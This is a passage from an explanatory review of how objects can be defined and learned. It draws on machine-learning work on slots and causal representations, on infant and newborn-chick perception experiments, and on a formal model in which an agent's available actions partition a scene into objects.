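*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes compositionality so that objects can affect each other's pixels. Its principle is that parts of the same thing interact in more complex ways than parts of different things. For example, a car can move without altering the street around it, but if only its front half moved, it would no longer be a car.

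They define the complexity of an interaction by how one variable changes the effect of another. If no pixel depends on both a and b, there is no interaction. If a pixel's value is p = a + b, both variables affect it, but raising a by one raises p by one whatever b is, so the interaction is first-order. If p = ab, raising a by one raises p by b. Each variable then changes the other's effect, which makes the interaction second-order.

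Suppose the plate is glossy and reflects the jar. A pixel on the plate might then have the value

p = plate colour + gloss × jar colour

If the gloss is the same in every scene, the plate and the jar have a first-order interaction. If the gloss varies from plate to plate, it is one of the plate's variables and the interaction is second-order. The 2023 theory excludes both cases because the pixel depends on two slots.

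The new condition requires that, for some number n, different slots interact at order n at most, while the two parts of any divided slot interact at order n + 1. With n = 0, this is equivalent to the 2023 conditions. The 2024 paper proves that models recover the slots for n = 0, 1 and 2 under some further technical conditions, and conjectures the same for larger n. It also proves that a model limited in this way will handle new combinations of objects it has seen separately.

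This makes the theory work for simple reflections, but not for one object hiding another. When the jar slides in front of the plate, a pixel switches abruptly from the plate's colour to the jar's. With n = 2, the theorem allows different slots to interact only through products of two variables, and such products can't describe this switch.

To test the idea, the researchers trained an autoencoder with two penalties, one on the decoder for using several slots for the same pixel and one on the encoder for using more variables than needed. They tested it on flat shapes that rarely overlapped (Sprites) and on rendered solids with shadows and reflections (CLEVR6). In this table, "grouping" measures how well the pixels that each slot mainly controls match a true object, and "separation" measures how far each pixel depends on only one slot. Both are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

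| Model | Sprites: grouping | Sprites: separation | CLEVR6: grouping | CLEVR6: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Capacity penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention, slots decoded separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The two penalties together help, but the capacity penalty accounts for most of the gain. The interaction penalty, the more direct test of the new principle, made grouping worse on CLEVR6 when used alone. The capacity penalty sometimes reduces interactions too, so the effects of the two penalties are hard to tell apart. Slot Attention, an established method, had the best separation on CLEVR6, but only because its decoder draws each slot separately and so can't draw reflections.

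### Two identical balls

Both theories assume that a picture determines its variables, and so do many methods that learn from actions, including Action-Controllable Factorization. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails when a scene contains interchangeable objects. If two identical blue balls swap places, no pixel changes, but a list that gives the first ball's position and then the second's does change, so the picture can't determine which list is right.

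Keeping track of the balls is also difficult. Suppose four identical balls sit at the corners of a square, which turns slowly through 90 degrees. The final picture is the same as the first, so the encoder must give it the same list, even though every ball has moved to the next corner. At some point during the turn, an entry in the list must therefore switch abruptly from describing one ball to describing another. A method that learns by comparing pictures before and after a small change can then lose track of which ball changed.

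Mansouri and colleagues address this by giving each object a slot, treating the slots as an unordered set, and matching them between the two pictures before comparing them. They trained on pairs of pictures in which one property of one object had changed, and measured the correlation between recovered and true properties, where 1 is perfect. For the positions of two, three and four flat shapes, an ordinary network scored 0.40, 0.25 and 0.21. When each shape had its own colour, so the picture determined the list, the same network scored at least 0.96. The slot method scored at least 0.98 without distinct colours.

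Colouring the shapes was enough to remove the failure, which is strong evidence that interchangeable objects caused it. The evidence for the new training method is weaker, because slots trained only to redraw the pictures encoded the positions just as accurately. The new method did better when colour, size and rotation also had to be recovered, scoring 0.93 to 0.95 compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the redrawing-only slots.

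With k objects, slots also reduce the kinds of change the program needs examples of by a factor of k, because every slot uses the same encoder. Moving one ball lets the program learn about position for all of them. These scenes had at most four objects on plain backgrounds.

### Learning fish from their motion

A program can also find the parts first and then build a scene generator from them. *Unsupervised Object Learning via Common Fate* (Tangemann, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) did this with 20,000 short videos of an animated aquarium. The program grouped points that moved together, cut out the moving regions, and trained one network to draw fish and another to draw backgrounds. It then composed new scenes by laying fish over a background, with nearer fish hiding those behind.

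The grouping step found only 67.4% of the fish, and 41.6% with an outline that overlapped the true one by at least half. Despite these errors, the fish network's completed outlines of fish at least half hidden overlapped the true shapes by 0.705 on average, compared with 0.271 for a perfect outline of just the visible part. The network had learned the shape of a whole fish from videos in which other fish often blocked the view.

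The finished generator let the researchers change the number of fish, their positions, their sizes or the background, one at a time. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this kind of separate intervention, but the researchers had built the separation into the design, so the generator isn't evidence that the program discovered it. The researchers' comparison with SPACE, an earlier method that learns everything at once from still pictures, is a better test of the role of motion. SPACE failed to pick out the fish, but its object network learned them much better when trained on the moving regions. Tangemann and colleagues suggest that a later system could also learn from an agent's interventions.

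### Recognising actions on unfamiliar objects

If objects are the parts that actions change separately, a program that represents them should recognise an action on an object it has never seen. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 100,000 pairs of pictures from simulated homes. Each pair showed a scene before and after one of seven actions, such as opening something or making it dirty, and the program had to name the action. The simulator had 24 types of object, and the hardest tests used types missing from the training pictures.

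Ordinary networks often learned a shortcut. For example, one network partly learned which actions usually go with which objects. In pictures of single objects, it identified 96% of actions correctly for familiar pairings, but only 36% for new ones. A second classifier could identify the object 87% of the time from the features the network used to recognise actions.

In scenes with many objects, the scores were:

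| Representation | Familiar object types | Unseen object types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary network with the true mask of the changed object | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Best method using learned slots | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The true mask helped, which supports the idea that dividing a scene into objects is useful. But the mask marked only the object that had changed, so it also showed the network where to look. A program that knew every object's outline would still have to work out which object had changed. The learned slots did worse than no slots, and the pictures redrawn from them were blurry. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers kept the slot encoder fixed while the ordinary network could adapt to the task.

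On 2,632 pairs from videos of real kitchens, the best method compared groups of image regions and scored 0.27 on unseen objects. Averaging the same features over the whole image scored 0.24, and an ordinary network with less pretraining scored 0.17. Pretraining on more varied images seems to have helped more than grouping did.

*Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (Alimisis and Diou, 2025) later set a new record on this benchmark. It represents an action as the difference between the features of the pictures before and after the action, and trains the network to give similar differences for the same action on different objects. One version computes this difference over the whole picture and the other over small square patches, so neither needs a list of objects.

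*Lost in the Slots* (2026) compared current slot methods with the dense features of large vision models, which describe every patch of a picture separately. The slots still did consistently worse on visual reasoning and on matching words to parts of a picture, however many slots were used, and they lost information about objects' properties. These results suggest that present methods for learning slots discard too much information, but they don't refute the definition of objects by separate interventions.

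### A check on a real device

Researchers usually test methods for finding causal variables on data they have generated to fit their own assumptions. As an alternative, *CausalVerse* (2025) offers realistic simulated scenes with known causes. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a physical tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. Five settings determine each picture: the levels of red, green and blue, and the angles of the two filters. The researchers chose these settings, so they knew the true values of the variables the methods had to find.

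None of the three methods tested recovered all five settings. The first compares data from different interventions, and its estimates had a correlation of only 0.285 with the true settings. On synthetic pictures of the same tunnel the correlation was 0.891, so noise from the real camera and light is a likely cause of the failure. The second method compares camera images with other sensor readings, and it recovered the colours but not the angles. The third, CITRIS, is an earlier method by Lippe and colleagues that learns from sequences of interventions. It failed on both the real and the synthetic pictures.

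A network trained with the right answers could read all five settings from the pictures, so the pictures did contain the information. Gamella and colleagues checked their code against the original experiments and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they can't rule out that different network designs would have worked. The tunnel always contains the same few parts, so it doesn't test whether a method can find objects, but the results do show that a proof of identifiability gives little assurance that a method will work with a real camera.

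### Independence in the picture and in the world

The rank condition and a push test different halves of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. The rank condition concerns information and measures whether two groups of pixels share any of the variables that produced them, while a push tests for influence by showing whether moving one part moves another. The two tests often give the same result, because parts that move together share a position. Brady and colleagues draw this connection to Spelke objects and add that parts can also share a colour or texture.

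Counting objects by rank and counting them by pushing give different answers for a painted mug. Suppose the mug stands in exactly the same place in every photograph, and a painter separately chooses one colour for its left half and one for its right. Because the position never varies, the generator needs only two variables, one for each half. Each half has rank 1 and the joint rank is 2, so the mug counts as two objects by rank, but pushing it would show that it is one.

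Two loose blocks can give the opposite result. If both are always painted from the same tin, they have separate positions but a single colour. Each has rank 3 and their joint rank is 5, one less than the sum, so under the condition they count as one object, even though a push separates them. If their paint sometimes differed even slightly, each would need its own colour variable and the joint rank would be 6. They would then count as two objects, although they would move exactly as before.

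Whether two blocks glued together count as one object or two depends on the other pictures. If no picture shows the glue broken, the blocks share a position and count as one object. If some do, the generator needs a position for each block, and the rank condition gives two objects even for a picture in which the blocks are still firmly stuck and a gentle push would move both.

The generator also has no rule for how one arrangement leads to another. It only turns a given arrangement into a picture. If a program changes the plate's position in the generator, the napkin on the plate stays where it was, hanging in the air, whereas a person who lifts the plate lifts the napkin too.

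Things that are easy to move separately can also fail the test for pictures. In the light tunnel, someone can turn a filter without touching the lamp, but both affect the same pixels, which breaks compositionality. A lamp on the kitchen table is easy to carry out of the room, but it would also break compositionality because it lights the jar, the plate and the napkin.

The theorems therefore support Schölkopf and colleagues' definition only when the things that vary separately in the pictures are also the things that can move separately in the world. A robot that learned its objects from pictures of the painted mug would wrongly treat half of the mug as an object it could pick up separately.

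## Whether infants and animals need to act in order to see objects

A robot may have to push two touching blocks to find the boundary between them. Adults can usually see most of the objects in a room without touching anything, but this ability might depend on what they have learned from a lifetime of handling things. The psychologist Jean Piaget, for example, thought that infants at first see only a patchwork of surfaces, and that they come to perceive objects over their first two years as they learn to coordinate looking, reaching, grasping and searching.

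In Piaget's view, action is necessary for seeing objects. A weaker hypothesis is that infants can see objects without acting on them, but acting makes them better at it. Another is that watching things move is enough, whoever or whatever moves them. Watching could be enough even if acting also helps, so evidence for one of the last two hypotheses is not evidence against the other. "Action" here means exerting a force on something, as in the definition of interactive perception, so it excludes eye movements, which every infant in these studies could make.

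Piaget observed that infants younger than about six months do not reach for a toy that is partly covered. This is weak evidence about what they see, because an infant who sees a whole toy may still be unable to reach for it. Later researchers therefore measured how long infants look at things.

### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested 32 infants of about four months, who were too young to reach out and grasp things. Half of them watched a rod slide from side to side behind a wooden block that hid its middle. The researchers repeated the display until the infants' looking time had fallen by half. They then took the block away and showed a complete rod and a broken one, with a gap where the block had been. Infants tend to look longer at new things, so an infant who had seen one long rod behind the block should look longer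 at the broken one.

Looking time rose by an average of 32.2 seconds when the broken rod first appeared, but by only 0.6 seconds for the complete rod. The other 16 infants had first watched a display in which the top of the rod moved and the bottom stayed still. Their looking time rose by about 8 seconds for each rod, so infants don't simply prefer rods with gaps.

The effect depended on motion. Infants who had seen a stationary rod behind the block later looked about equally at the complete and broken rods. They had been paying attention, because in another experiment infants noticed when the gap in the broken rod was larger than the block, so that parts they had seen were missing. Kellman and Spelke conclude that the infants had no definite impression of what was behind the block.

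Matching colours and shapes made no measurable difference. When a rod and an irregular polygon moved together above and below the block, infants again looked longer at the version with a gap. Ten college students responded differently to the same displays. They judged the stationary rod to be connected, and they were less convinced by the moving rod and polygon than by any other display they judged to be a single object.

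For half the infants in the first experiment, the rod behind the block was two separate pieces moving together. They couldn't see any difference between it and a whole rod, so they presumably mistook the two pieces for one object. A video model can make the same mistake with two blocks that move together on a tray. The infants could perceive an object just by watching, but watching couldn't guarantee that they perceived it correctly.

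Infants connect the ends of a rod only for some kinds of shared motion. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth* (Kellman, Spelke and Short, 1986) found that they also do so when the rod moves up and down, or towards and away from them. But infants of this age did not connect the ends when the rod only rotated, or when the rod and the block moved together. Infants therefore seem to use a narrower rule than "whatever moves rigidly together is one thing".

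All of this evidence relies on looking times, which psychologists have long argued about. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants and found that infants look longer at things that look different and, separately, at events that are unexpected, so a long look can have more than one cause. This is less of a problem for the rod experiment than for most, because the comparison infants saw the same test rods and had no preference between them.

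These results are strong evidence against the idea that infants must learn to reach and grasp before they can see a partly hidden object as one thing. Because four-month-olds have already had four months to watch things move, the results don't show that the ability is present at birth, which Kellman and Spelke were inclined to believe. When Alan Slater and colleagues ran a similar test on newborns in 1990, the infants looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two short pieces. In 1995 Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found that two-month-olds could connect the ends if less of the rod was hidden. The ability therefore seems to develop while infants see a great deal but handle very little. This is consistent with learning by watching, although the visual system could also be maturing without much help from experience.

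### Moving the infant instead of the rod

When an infant moves, the images of nearby and distant things shift by different amounts, much as they do when the things themselves move. An infant might therefore learn where objects end by moving. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987), in *Object and Observer Motion in the Perception of Objects by Infants*, tested this with 32 infants, about 16 weeks old, each seated in a chair that an experimenter swung from side to side.

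For 16 infants, the rod behind the block stayed still while the chair moved. The researchers arranged the distances so that the rod's image shifted against the block and the background exactly as much as in the 1983 experiment with a moving rod. For the other 16, a hidden bar joined the rod to the chair, so the rod moved but kept the same position relative to the infant.

The effect occurred only when the rod itself moved. Of the infants whose rod moved with them, 14 of 16 looked longer at the broken rod in the test. Of those who moved past a stationary rod, 8 of 16 did, as expected by chance. The infants could apparently distinguish the motion of things in the room from the image motion caused by their own movement, as the program in *rt-RISeg* also has to do. They couldn't crawl yet, so they could not have learned to do this by crawling.

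The experiment supports the view that observing motion is enough, but only if the object itself moves. It does not show whether infants would have learned more by moving themselves. An adult pushed the chair, so no infant chose where to go or felt the effort of moving.

Four-month-olds do have some ability to handle objects. In *Effects of Motion and Figural Goodness on Haptic Object Perception in Infancy* (Streri and Spelke, 1989), infants of this age held a ring in each hand without being able to see them. The two rings moved rigidly together. The infants then saw connected and separate rings, and their looking suggested that they had felt a single connected object, even when the rings they held differed in material, weight, texture and shape. Infants therefore seem to treat co-movement as a sign of unity in touch as well as in sight. An infant's own hands can supply evidence about where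 an object ends, which supports the idea that action helps, but the result gives no sign that infants must handle objects before they can see them as units.

### Sticky mittens

If handling helps infants perceive the world, early practice should speed up their progress. In 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds mittens covered in soft Velcro and toys with matching hooks, so an infant who swatted at a toy would pick it up. Parents ran the training at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks.

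van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed this study and the 17 that followed it. After training, Needham's infants made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained infants. They also looked at the training toys for 68 seconds, compared with 33. With new toys there was no difference in looking. The researchers had not measured looking before the training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

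A later study by Libertus and Needham did measure reaching beforehand. The share of time spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% in infants with sticky mittens, and from 5% to 12% in infants whose parents moved the toys for them. The mittens group gained more percentage points, but both groups ended at about two and a half times their starting level. Van den Berg and Gredebäck warn that the difference between the groups at the start makes the result hard to interpret. Some other studies found the benefit only two months later, and others found none. In one, infants whose toys did not stick to their mittens reached more than infants whose toys did.

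The largest careful test found nothing. van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, randomly assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to sticky mittens, to watching a parent move the blocks, or to no training. Each group had 32 infants. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and measures in advance and tracked the infants' fingers with motion sensors. Each infant had eight chances to reach for a toy on each visit. The number of times infants did so rose between visits in every group:

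| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 |
| Watching a parent | 74 | 114 |
| None | 84 | 133 |

Infants with no training improved as much as the others. The mittens group trained for an average of 90 minutes in total, less than the 140 that ten minutes a day would give, but leaving out infants who trained for under an hour did not change the result. Klaus Libertus, who had reported the earlier benefit, was one of the researchers and helped check how parents carried out the training, which makes poor execution a less likely explanation for the failure to find that benefit again.

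A more basic limitation of the mittens studies is that none of them tested whether an infant sees one object or two. They measured reaching, attention, and how infants understand other people's actions, and a few tested whether infants could mentally rotate an object or detect the cause of a collision. In the collision study, four-and-a-half-month-olds who had worn sticky mittens noticed when a film of one ball striking another ran in reverse, and infants who had worn ordinary mittens did not. The benefit disappeared in new situations. Even in this study, infants had to see two balls before they could notice which one struck the other.

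The most relevant study of handling is an earlier one without mittens. In 2000, Needham reported that young infants who explored objects more actively were better at finding the boundary between two objects. This supports the hypothesis that action helps, but the infants already differed in how much they explored, so a third factor, such as general alertness, could explain both their exploration and their skill at finding boundaries.

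### Understanding actions without performing them

The mittens seem to have a more consistent effect on how infants understand other people's reaching. In the usual test, an infant repeatedly watches a person reach for one of two toys, and then the toys swap places. An infant who thinks the person wanted a particular toy should look longer when the person reaches to the old place for the other toy than when the person reaches to the new place for the same toy. Untrained three-month-olds usually look equally at both outcomes, but in one study 200 seconds with the mittens was enough to change this. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent samples with broadly similar effects.

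Infants' own action does not appear to be necessary even for understanding other people's reaches. In five experiments by Shari Liu and colleagues (2019), three-month-olds who had never worn the mittens were sensitive to whether a person reached efficiently. According to van den Berg and Gredebäck, an analysis combining these with five earlier experiments found a larger effect in infants who had trained with the mittens. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, report that three-month-olds who can't yet reach can also attribute goals to people who do. In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) describe these two sets of results as "seemingly contradictory", but both make sense if action helps without being necessary.

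It is also unclear whether moving the toy is what helps infants. The mittens also change what infants see, because a toy that sticks to a hand moves with it. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, note that the benefit may come from this extra information rather than from the motor experience.

Adults born without hands allow a different test because they have never been able to perform the hand movements they see. In *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, these participants perceived, predicted and remembered other people's arm and hand movements as efficiently as people with typical arms, with some variation between individuals. This is good evidence that people can understand movements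 they cannot make, but much weaker evidence that they can see objects without having acted on them. People without hands may still push and grasp things with their feet or mouth, so these participants had grown up acting on objects.

### Chicks that never touch an object

Researchers can't ethically raise a child in a room where nothing can be handled, but they can do something close to this with chickens. Newly hatched chicks can walk, and they imprint on (become attached to) the first conspicuous object they see. Since 2013, Justin Wood's group has reared chicks in chambers whose only objects are images on screens. The chicks can approach these objects and look at them, but can't peck them loose, push them or pick them up. To test what a chick recognises, the researchers show two objects on opposite walls and measure how long it stays near each.

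*One-Shot Object Parsing in Newborn Chicks* (Wood and Wood, 2021) reports an experiment in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then each spent several days with one object rotating in front of one background. The object and background always appeared together, so a chick that learned only which features occur together would have had no reason to separate them. In the hardest trials, the familiar object appeared on a new background, opposite a new object on the familiar background. As a group, the chicks still spent more time with the familiar object. They also recognised it when it was turned by up to 60 degrees.

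Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, raised artificial agents in a virtual copy of the chamber. The agents could walk, turn, and look up and down, and they learned by reinforcement to approach the object. They could move in much the same ways as the chicks, but their networks learned the object together with its background and failed when the background changed. Moving around was therefore not enough for them to learn where the object ended. Because the networks learned from scratch, the comparison is better evidence of what a chick's brain contributes to the task than of what machines can do in general. Video models that learn only by watching do find many objects.

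Whether the chicks learn to recognise an object depends a good deal on what they see. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that chicks could recognise an object from new angles after seeing only three images of it, 15 degrees apart. But *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) reports that chicks raised with moving line drawings did not learn to recognise them, while chicks raised with solid-looking versions of the same objects did. Motion was not enough without visible surfaces, which fits Spelke's principles because they apply to surfaces and not to outlines.

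Chicks also seem able to perceive partly hidden objects. Slater and colleagues (1996) describe chicks that imprinted on a partly covered triangle and later chose a complete one.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks can follow an object that goes out of sight. Eight chicks grew up with a single virtual object that was never hidden. In the test, the object went behind one of two screens, and all eight chicks spent more time near the correct one. In harder trials, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it off to one side, and seven of the eight still searched in the right place.

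A second experiment tried to teach chicks the opposite by showing them an object that always went behind one screen and came out from behind the other, without crossing the space between them. After thousands of these events, all four chicks raised this way still waited at the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised with normal events. Wood and colleagues take this as evidence that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary experience. But the experiment had only eight chicks, and a simpler explanation is that a chick goes to the last place it saw the object without forming any expectation about its path.

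The chick experiments give the clearest evidence against the claim that an animal must handle objects before it can see them. They don't rule out a role for walking, because each step changed the chick's view. Chickens are also much more capable at hatching than humans are at birth, so a chick might not need experience that an infant does. Seeing motion does affect chicks, though. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks developed impaired object permanence after being raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place. Those chicks, like the others, had never been able to move an object themselves.

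## How the list of objects changes with the actions available

Infants and chicks can pick out objects they have never moved, but whether a jar and its lid count as one object or two still depends on whether anyone can twist the lid. A small formal model shows how the list of objects changes when an agent gains new actions, and why the actions considered must be limited.

### The partition model

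Divide the scene into pieces much smaller than any object. Let m_a(p) be the rigid motion, including any rotation, that action a gives to piece p when the agent starts from the scene as it stands. A piece that stays where it is has zero motion. Two pieces p and q belong to the same object for an action set A if every action in A moves them together:

p ~ q for A if and only if m_a(p) = m_a(q) for every a in A

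If p always moves with q, and q always moves with r, then p always moves with r. The rule therefore divides the scene into cells that don't overlap, and each set of actions gives exactly one such division.

Suppose the agent learns new actions, so that its action set grows from A to a larger set B. If two pieces move together under every action in B, they also move together under every action in A, because A is part of B. Each cell for B therefore lies inside a cell for A, so new actions can split an object but cannot merge two objects into one.

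An action can also be a sequence of steps, in which case m_a(p) is the overall motion from start to finish. Sequences matter because some things can be separated only in stages, such as a shelf that has to be unbolted from a wall before it can be pulled off.

Two agents with different action sets can pool their results by taking the overlaps between their cells. They may do better still by acting together. For example, two robots with one gripper each can open a jar that neither could open alone, because one can hold the jar while the other twists the lid.

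### How averaging breaks the result

Many practical programs average how much two pieces move together across actions and count them as one object if the average passes a cut-off, rather than requiring them to move together under every action. With an average, new actions can merge two objects by raising their score above the cut-off.

Suppose a program counts two pieces as one object if they move together under more than half of the available actions. An agent has a jar with a lid and two actions: a push that moves both pieces together and a twist that separates them. The pieces move together under only one of the two actions, so the program counts two objects. If the agent learns eight more ways of pushing, the pieces move together under nine of the ten actions, and the program counts one object, although the agent can still take the lid off.

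Averaging can also produce groups that don't form a partition. Suppose there are three actions, and p and q move together under actions 1 and 2, q and r under actions 2 and 3, and p and r only under action 2. With a cut-off of 0.6, p belongs with q (2/3) and q with r (2/3), but p does not belong with r (1/3). The program then needs another rule to decide where the object ends.

Programs average because measurements are noisy. If tracking errors make two parts of a solid object seem to separate in 5% of pushes, the strict rule has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of wrongly splitting them within 20 pushes. Averaging similarly helps the video models that simulate pokes, because it cancels motion unrelated to the poke.

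A better remedy is to weigh each action by whether it could have separated the parts, as in the earlier example of the two touching patches. A push moves a jar and its tight lid together whether they are one solid piece or two pieces screwed together, so any number of pushes leaves the odds that they are one piece unchanged. A single twist that visibly separates them can outweigh all those pushes. This method needs a prediction of what each action would do to joined and unjoined parts, which a plain average does not need.

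### Three agents in one room

Suppose two bolts with slotted heads hold the shelf to the wall in the room with the jar and the plate. The table has glued joints and is too heavy for any of the agents to move. The napkin is stiff enough to move rigidly. Each agent can do everything the previous one can.

| Agent | Objects it can move separately | Undivided remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes at table height | jar with lid; plate with napkin | table, shelf, bolts, wall |
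| Has two grippers | jar; lid; plate; napkin | table, shelf, bolts, wall |
| Has two grippers and a screwdriver | jar; lid; plate; napkin; shelf; each of the two bolts | table, wall |

Counting the remainder as one cell, the agents have three, five and eight cells, and each partition refines the one before.

The pushing agent can slide the plate but cannot reach the napkin on top. An agent with one gripper could lift the napkin, but twisting the lid would turn the whole jar. A second gripper adds a new kind of action, holding one part still while moving the other, which lets the agent separate the jar from its lid. The screwdriver moves only the bolts, and the grippers then pull the shelf away.

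Unlike the other cells, the remainder is a cell only because none of its pieces moves. The rule therefore puts the table and the shelf in one cell, although they don't touch. Adding Spelke's cohesion principle would separate the table from the shelf and wall, but the pushing agent would still have no evidence of a boundary between the shelf and the wall. Labeling such a region "not yet divided" would be more accurate than labeling it an object. SpelkeBench avoids the problem by leaving out immovable things.

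### Why a saw needs a limit

If the agent also has a saw that cuts any material, it can cut any two pieces apart and move them separately, so every piece becomes an object. If the pieces are one-centimetre cubes, a shelf 80 cm long, 20 cm deep and 2 cm thick is 3,200 objects. The refinement result still holds, but the list is useless because it would be the same for a solid plank as for 3,200 loose cubes stacked in the same shape. An agent with no actions has the opposite problem, since everything it sees falls into one cell.

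The definition of objects as parts that "in principle permit separate interventions" has this weakness too, because someone can in principle saw a plate in half and move the halves separately.

One solution is to rate each action by the effort it takes and allow only those within a limit. Two pieces then belong to the same object if the action that separates them with the least effort exceeds the limit. A higher limit allows more actions, so the partitions form a hierarchy, with each object dividing into smaller ones as the limit rises.

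Suppose the agent needs two seconds to lift the napkin, five seconds to unscrew the lid, one minute to remove a bolt, three minutes to take down the shelf, and twenty minutes to saw through the table. Any time budget between five seconds and one minute gives the list for two grippers. Because this range is wide, the list depends less on an arbitrary choice of budget.

A boundary between objects also differs from a place where someone happened to cut, because separation takes much less time or effort at a boundary than it does nearby. Unscrewing the lid takes seconds, while cutting the jar one centimetre lower takes far longer. Sawing through the table 40 cm from the end takes as long as sawing through it at 41 cm, so neither place is a boundary. A chocolate bar is an intermediate case, because it snaps only somewhat more easily along its grooves than between them.

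The list of objects also depends on which kind of limit is placed on actions. Sliding a 30-kilogram pot across a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4 takes about 120 newtons, while tearing a page out of a book takes only a few. An agent limited to 50 newtons would therefore count the page as separate from the book, but not the pot as separate from the table. Requiring actions to be reversible rules out the saw and keeps the screwdriver, but it also rules out picking an apple. Limiting the number of steps could favour the saw, since sawing repeats one simple movement while taking down a shelf requires several different ones. No single limit produces the list that most people would give.

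### Interventions as things an agent can do

Schölkopf and colleagues write that the causal variables a program can extract from data, and how fine-grained they are, also depend on the interventions, changes in the data and other training signals available. They add that anyone who specifies a causal model has to decide which interventions to allow. They don't give a rule for how the variables should change when new interventions become possible.

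Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, provides a framework in which to work this out. Cohen treats an action as whatever running a policy does to the world, so each action a is a function that turns one complete state s into another, a(s). The agent works with a simpler description of the state, x(s). This description is accurate if acting and then describing the result always gives the same answer as predicting from the description:

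x(a(s)) = a′(x(s)) for every action a and state s

where a′ is the agent's model of the action.

Suppose the agent's description contains only the jar's position, which is 30 cm from the edge of the table, and one action pushes the lid 10 cm to the right. If the agent can't remove the lid, the push always moves the jar to 40 cm, so the jar's position is enough to predict the result. If the agent learns to unscrew the lid and put it on the table, the same push moves the jar to 40 cm when the lid is on and leaves it at 30 cm when the lid is off. The agent can't predict which will happen from the jar's position alone, so it has to start describing the lid separately.

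In Cohen's framework, a mechanism is a rule that predicts one variable from others and keeps working after many different actions. An action is a surgical intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism and leaves the rest working. In a row of dominoes, for example, the fall of each domino predicts the fall of the next. A robot that places a barrier between two dominoes breaks one of these rules. If its arm also knocks a domino out of the row, it breaks others, so which mechanisms an agent can change separately depends partly on its skill.

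People also reason about actions they can't perform, such as removing the moon to see what would happen to the tides. Cohen leaves open which imagined actions a model should include, but suggests that perhaps only the physically possible ones matter, a limit that would still allow the saw.

### Choosing the actions first

Cohen's surgical interventions depend on which mechanisms the agent has found. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) instead starts with the actions, to avoid a circular definition. To show that an action intervened only on X, someone has to show that it affected everything else through X. But that requires knowing what X causes, which the intervention was supposed to reveal.

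They therefore choose a set of elementary actions and use it to define the causal structure. X causes Y if the set contains just two kinds of action: those that change X while preserving the relation between X and Y, and those that leave X unchanged while changing the relation.

One of their examples is an urn of red and blue balls. The agent can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and it can add or remove a red ball. Swapping changes the number of blue balls but preserves the relation "red = total − blue", because the total stays the same. Adding a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. If the agent could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue balls, even with the same urn and balls.

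The result also depends on which actions count as elementary. To raise the number of blue balls without changing the number of red ones, the agent must add a red ball and then swap it for a blue one. If this two-step sequence counted as a single elementary action, it would fit neither kind, and the definition would give no causal direction. Janzing and Garrido Mejia argue that some actions are obviously more elementary than others in real cases, but they don't try to explain where this ranking comes from in general. Their definition therefore needs a limit on complexity, much as the partition model does.

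### When an experiment cannot fail

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, examine how actions connect to interventions. An action is something a person or machine does in the world. An intervention is an operation inside a model, here a causal Bayesian network. This model has a graph showing which variables directly affect which, and a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities from the values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules and keeps the others.

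Testing the model requires an interpretation, a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. The model is valid under an interpretation if, whenever an action counts as an intervention, its results match the model's prediction for that intervention.

They illustrate the difficulty with an imagined conversation. Omar has measured two related quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change the distribution of A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well. Omar then sets B to 5 in a different way that leaves A's distribution unchanged, and Sofia takes this as proof. But Sofia would have rejected any attempt that changed A, so the experiment could not have counted against her claim even if B caused A.

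Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action counts as an intervention only if it changes the chosen variables as specified, leaves the rules for all the others intact, and creates no dependencies that the graph excludes. Every model that fits the undisturbed data is then valid, including one with an arrow from A to B and one with that arrow reversed.

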